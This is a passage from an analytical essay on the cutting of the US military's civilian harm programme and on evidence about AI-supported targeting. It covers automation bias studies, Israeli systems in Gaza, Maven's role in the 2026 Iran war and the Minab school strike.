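The Army's acting secretary called the programme redundant in February 2025, and the Army proposed cancelling both the plan and the 2023 instruction. The criticism has some merit, since international humanitarian law already requires precautions and Central Command had issued its own policies on civilian casualties in 2016 and 2018. But those policies did not prevent the Kabul strike of 2021, and most other commands had less experience. On 29 May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the centre.

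The staff went without waiting for Congress.

| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | About 40 (January 2025) | 9 (September 2025) |
| Central Command | 16 | 1 |
| Whole programme | Just under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time |

The Department of War says the centre lost "approximately two thirds" of its staff, but a fall from 40 to nine is a loss of more than three quarters. Turse reports that Central Command previously had ten people working on civilian harm. Before the cuts, the whole programme cost an estimated $80 million, including $7 million a year for the centre.

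The Army also stopped paying for the database and for red team instructors. The database matters most for Lewis's approach, because it would have let analysts do studies like his without first collecting the records from each command. It was due to open on 1 October 2025. The DoD Inspector General describes it as on schedule in one place, but reports in another that users found it unusable in testing.

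*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that, according to current and former officials, the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year. This is an informed guess. The air campaign in Yemen from March to May 2025 killed 153 civilians and wounded 243, by the Pentagon's count, but it took place while the programme was being cut. The centre was still advising Central Command on how to judge reports from local groups, and the campaign ended before the centre could send extra staff. We therefore can't tell from the toll how much harm a full programme would have prevented, or how much its absence would have caused.

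The annual report says the centre later carried out a classified study of lessons from Yemen. Wes Bryant, the centre's former chief of harm assessments, told Turse its contribution was "nominal", and a serving official said the centre was "boxed out" when it tried to examine the strikes. Officials also said the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The Pentagon forced Bryant out, and he believes it kept the centre open mainly to be able to say it was obeying the law.

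### The inspector general and the Pentagon's reply

On 13 May 2026 the DoD Inspector General reported that the Pentagon had not fully met any of the plan's 11 objectives by the end of fiscal 2025. In February 2025, seven were mostly complete and four partly complete, although an appendix to the report gives the figures as six and five. By July all 11 were at risk because offices had stopped work.

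"Mostly complete" is also a generous label, because an objective received it if more than half its actions were complete or mostly complete, and an action could count as mostly complete when offices were only on track to finish it. Some of the most important work had barely started. Only three of the ten commands could show that they had even partly covered the civilian environment in their operational plans.

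The plan had problems before Hegseth arrived. At least 14 offices had difficulty finding and training qualified people. The steering committee of senior officials that ran the plan did not decide which office was responsible for each action until December 2024, with less than a year to go. There are no reports that it has met since. In their 2024 report, Lewis and colleagues' top recommendation was that this committee review progress every year.

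The inspector general recommended that the Pentagon draw up a plan for complying with the law, including the people and tools it would need. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, saw no need for one. He said the Pentagon had appointed the senior official Congress required and the centre still had full-time staff. He added that the centre and the policy should reflect "current leadership's priorities and direction". The Joint Staff also said the Pentagon was meeting its legal duties.

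The inspector general rejected this answer because the law gives the official and the centre specific tasks, such as setting common standards for recording harm and sharing lessons. Even if an office exists, it may be unable to do these tasks with nine people and no database. The recommendation was still unresolved when the report came out.

Colby had already partly changed his position by then. In April 2026 he proposed to Hegseth that the programme restart with 70 full-time staff, about 35 percent of its former size, the option the nine commanders had chosen a year earlier. Under his plan, regional commands would rebuild their teams, and the centre would move from the Army to the Joint Staff. In late August Defense One reported that a partial revival could come soon, but the Pentagon had not announced one. The law requiring the centre was still in force when the inspector general reported,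 and Colby's review of the wider policy is due by 31 December 2026.

However, when a group of countries met at NATO headquarters in September 2026 to discuss protecting civilians in combat, the United States sent no delegation, even though it had co-founded the effort. Allam and Rose (2026) reported this in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*.

### A matter of will?

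Lewis and Ilachinski wrote in 2022 that what remained was "a matter of will". Later events partly support their view. While Austin backed the plan, the Pentagon gained a policy, a centre and nearly 200 staff in under three years. Under Hegseth, it lost most of the staff within months, even though the law had not changed and the commanders wanted to keep the programme.

A lack of will does not explain the slow hiring or the database that failed its user tests, and AI hardly featured in the plan even when the plan had the secretary's full support. The centre made the most progress on AI in the fiscal year that it lost most of its staff. Army units were already adopting Maven for other reasons, so the centre could add civilian data to software that commanders wanted. AI that protects civilians may have a better chance as part of such software than as a separate programme that each new secretary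 can cut.

The will to carry out the plan also cannot replace evidence that its measures work. In March 2024, while Austin was still in office, the GAO recommended that the Pentagon set goals and metrics for judging the plan's effect. Officials in one part of the department had told the auditors they did not know what the plan was ultimately supposed to achieve. The Pentagon rejected the recommendation, so its records show how many people it hired and trained, but not whether its strikes harmed fewer civilians as a result.

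## Objections and the experience of AI-supported targeting

Most critics of AI in targeting write about decision-support systems without responding to Larry Lewis. This software analyses information or suggests targets for human decision-makers, and militaries use most of these systems to find things to attack. Stewart and Hinds (2023), writing as advisers to the International Committee of the Red Cross, come closest to addressing Lewis in *Algorithms of war*. They accept that developers could design such software to protect civilians, and they link to the 2022 CNA report for examples. They dispute the broader claim that decision-support software will make war safer for civilians, but several of their points also apply to CNA's tools.

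### Unreliable data

Stewart and Hinds warn that the data behind these systems may be biased, wrong or deliberately corrupted. When one program's output feeds the next, a small early error can grow, and the person reading the final result has almost no way to trace the error.

They add that some information takes time to collect, however fast the software is. To establish a civilian pattern of life, observers have to watch people's routines as they happen. After the 2021 Kabul strike, the head of US Central Command said his forces had lacked "the luxury of time" to do so. Old drone footage would not have shown the current pattern, because the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed how people moved around the city.

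Lewis and his CNA colleagues agree that militaries have poor data on civilians. Their best reply is that two of the four proposed alerts, for newcomers and for protected symbols, rely on current images rather than old records. Incomplete records can also help if the software uses them only to add warnings. A list of half the schools in a city could protect those schools without putting the others in more danger, as long as planners don't assume the list is complete.

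The data company Palantir already sells something similar. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir check that requires operators to search for schools, hospitals and housing within a set distance of a target. The search always covers the US no-strike list, which can be out of date, and the user chooses the distance and any other data. A second Palantir product, which the US Air Force uses, has optional AI for detecting civilians, including transient ones. This feature is close to CNA's first alert, but the article doesn't report its error rates or whether the Air Force uses it in real operations.

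### Trusting the software too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on software more than its accuracy warrants. People may act on bad advice or fail to act because no alert appeared. The second error is the greater danger for CNA's tools, since a crew could take the lack of an alert as proof that the area is clear.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries respond to advice. Each participant saw ten partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

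Participants changed 23 percent of their answers after receiving advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people too trusting, but these figures don't measure how often people were wrong to follow the AI's advice, because changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong.

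In a later study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 young, university-educated civilians from the earlier survey. On the easier pictures, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers estimated from their model that the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

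The same study reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials, but this figure is probably misleading as a measure of distrust. It is based on 516 trials, almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice, so it seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

Soldiers may also be warier of software than of people. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes an experiment he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, published as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). According to the abstract, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting system. They were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software than when it came from human intelligence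 officers, especially if the expected collateral damage was high. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed.

Shereshevsky found no automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. The study also concerns recommendations to attack, and distrusting those may spare civilians, while ignoring an alert about civilians could kill them. In an example from Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

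None of these experiments tested what people do when an alert fails to appear. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their study. They also cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. A better detector might therefore make its users less watchful in the few cases it misses.

Lewis and his co-authors have a good answer to the danger of bad advice, since their safety-net software can stop an attack but never start one. Their answer is weaker for cases where the software gives no warning. Developers could make the screen show which areas the camera had not covered and which records were old, and commanders could still require a human check, but that check may be the first step dropped under time pressure. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, describes a related problem, in which AI-supported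 workflows filter out options before a commander has weighed them.

### More strikes, more harm

Militaries often want decision-support software because it lets them act faster than the enemy. Supporters say the time saved can go into tactical patience. Stewart and Hinds reply that this oversimplifies targeting, because people need time to understand the situation and find alternatives throughout planning, not only at the moment of firing. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told Air & Space Forces Magazine that she also sees a tension between speed and a thorough check for civilians. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics repeated the warning at a hearing in Washington in September 2026.

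Invented figures show how software could make each strike safer while harming more people overall.

| | Strikes | Civilian harm rate | Strikes that harm civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower targeting | 1,000 | 4% | 40 |
| Faster targeting with protective tools | 3,000 | 2% | 60 |
| Faster targeting without them | 3,000 | 4% | 120 |

The second row has half the rate of the first but 20 more harmful strikes. To keep the total at 40, the rate would have to fall to about 1.3 percent.

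The third row gives the best reply on Lewis's behalf. If the military was going to carry out 3,000 strikes anyway, the protective tools prevented 60 harmful ones. The objection is then an argument against faster targeting, and the case for the alerts becomes stronger.

That reply fails if the protective tools cause some of the extra strikes. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told the magazine that getting approval for a target in Syria in 2015 could take more than 45 days, partly because some targets required complete certainty of no collateral damage. Software that reassures commanders could shorten such delays. Some of the strikes it made possible would be safe ones that had been needlessly delayed by caution, but others would harm civilians the software missed.

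Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany make a more basic version of the argument. The law permits armies to attack military targets but doesn't require them to hit them all, and armies have often held back partly because they couldn't find or strike every target. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. Even if every target is lawful, the total destruction could be far greater. One remedy he discusses is to presume that AI-assisted strikes are illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold.

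Shereshevsky says this argument is theoretical, and he leaves open whether a determined army would cause as much destruction without the software. But CNA's alerts would do little to prevent much of the harm that worries him, because the alerts warn of civilians a commander doesn't know about, and the commander would already expect and accept that harm.

### Protection as a selling point

Talk of protecting civilians might also make systems built for attack look more acceptable. This is more a suspicion than a developed argument against CNA. Stewart and Hinds come close to this objection when they note that new military technology often comes with promises of less civilian harm, and that these promises don't always come true. They want people to challenge such claims, but they don't accuse CNA of making anyone's weapons look more acceptable.

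The suspicion is reasonable because the same software can serve both targeting and civilian protection. Palantir markets its civilian checks alongside its targeting tools, and the Pentagon's civilian protection centre put its map layer inside Palantir's Maven Smart System. A defender of Lewis could answer that militaries will buy targeting software anyway, so leaving out the civilian data would protect nobody. Kahn and colleagues report that, with Maven, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the Iraq war. That gives commanders a reason to want the software with or without civilian data.

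This justifies adding protective features, but not describing the whole system as protective. To support that description, a military would need to show that fewer civilians were harmed after it adopted the software, taking account of any increase in strikes.

### Israeli tools in Gaza

Israel has used several AI systems to help choose targets in Gaza. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* cites investigative reporting that one system, Habsora or "the Gospel", recommended more sites to bomb than human analysts could, including the homes of junior operatives. Another, Lavender, helped search databases of suspected combatants.

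Project Ploughshares' *AI targeting in Gaza and beyond* notes that human analysts must approve the Gospel's targets, but that outsiders don't know how they decide. Early press reports said that people reviewing Lavender's suggestions had only seconds for each one. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong. Drawing on later reporting, they say that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders would accept.

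Air & Space Forces Magazine cites a *Washington Post* investigation that found Israel used AI to generate new targets after exhausting a list compiled over years. The army also reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept for each high-level Hamas operative from one to 15. Spink suggests this further increased civilian casualties. The Israeli military says that human analysts make the final decisions and that those decisions comply with the law.

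If the reports are right, the war in Gaza supports the objection about scale. It provides little evidence about CNA's alerts, because a commander who has already accepted 15 civilian deaths may not stop when software detects a family. Outsiders also can't tell how much of the death toll was due to the software, since the army loosened its limits on civilian deaths during the same war.

### Maven in the Iran war

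The United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. US officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that information which used to take hours or days to reach senior commanders now took minutes. Strikes hit some 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, by the count in CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*

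Reports differ on what the AI contributed. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Anthropic's Claude, a language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers and does not directly create targets. These accounts may partly overlap, because an officer can turn a point of interest into a target.

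### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one US Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Published death tolls range from more than 150 to at least 175, the figure in Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. CIGI gives at least 157, and The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) reported 165, including 110 schoolgirls. Most of the dead were children, according to all the accounts.

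The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. According to Air Force Times, Amnesty International analyzed satellite images and found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website and was active on social media.

US databases still listed the site as military. Central Command officers created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to *New York Times* reporting quoted by Futurism. The Decoder, citing a *Los Angeles Times* report, says an analyst had noticed the changes years earlier, but the note was missed because the systems were not connected.

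The first accounts mostly cleared AI of blame. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said that people had made the error. The article explains that the military mainly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, and the Minab compound was a fixed site already on file.

A Bloomberg investigation in September complicated that view. Erfan (2026) summarises its findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter article. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry blamed old intelligence, cuts to civilian protection staff, and too much reliance on AI under time pressure. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information, but it did not. The newsletter's headline overstates AI's role, which was only one of several causes the officials gave.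 Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

Warnings may have existed elsewhere. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) says that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. Press TV is an Iranian state outlet, though it attributes the claim to CNN. Both accounts could be true if Maven did not pass on the database's warnings.

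As of 20 September 2026, the Pentagon had not published its report on the school strike in Iran. By 11 March, its initial inquiry had pointed to a US strike and a probable intelligence error (Washington Post, 2026). More than 120 days after the strike, the government had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings (Associated Press, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In September, a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation, while officials told Bloomberg that the report had been almost complete for months.

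### Would CNA's alerts have caught the error?

One can only infer from press accounts whether any of the four alerts would have helped, but the one that compares old and new images had the best chance. If planners had based their collateral damage estimate on an image from before the wall went up, the software might have flagged the wall, the separate entrances and the playground markings. If they had used a recent image and misread the school as a military building, the software would have found no change.

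The other three would probably have missed it. An alert for newcomers might not have picked out the pupils, who were the building's normal occupants, and a cruise missile has no crew watching live video of the target. The misassociation alert would have had no vehicle to check, and no account mentions a protected symbol at the school.

A search of public records would have been more promising than any of the four. Palantir's civilian check should have found the school if the user had included business listings or a current list of schools. The Minab strike is evidence of how a military used a targeting system at high speed, with old records and few people to question them. It is not evidence that such a check fails, because it is not publicly known whether anyone ran it on the site.

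After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies for staff to review. If it had flagged even 5 percent of the first day's 1,000 targets, staff would have had 50 cases to check, at a time when Central Command had one civilian harm specialist left.
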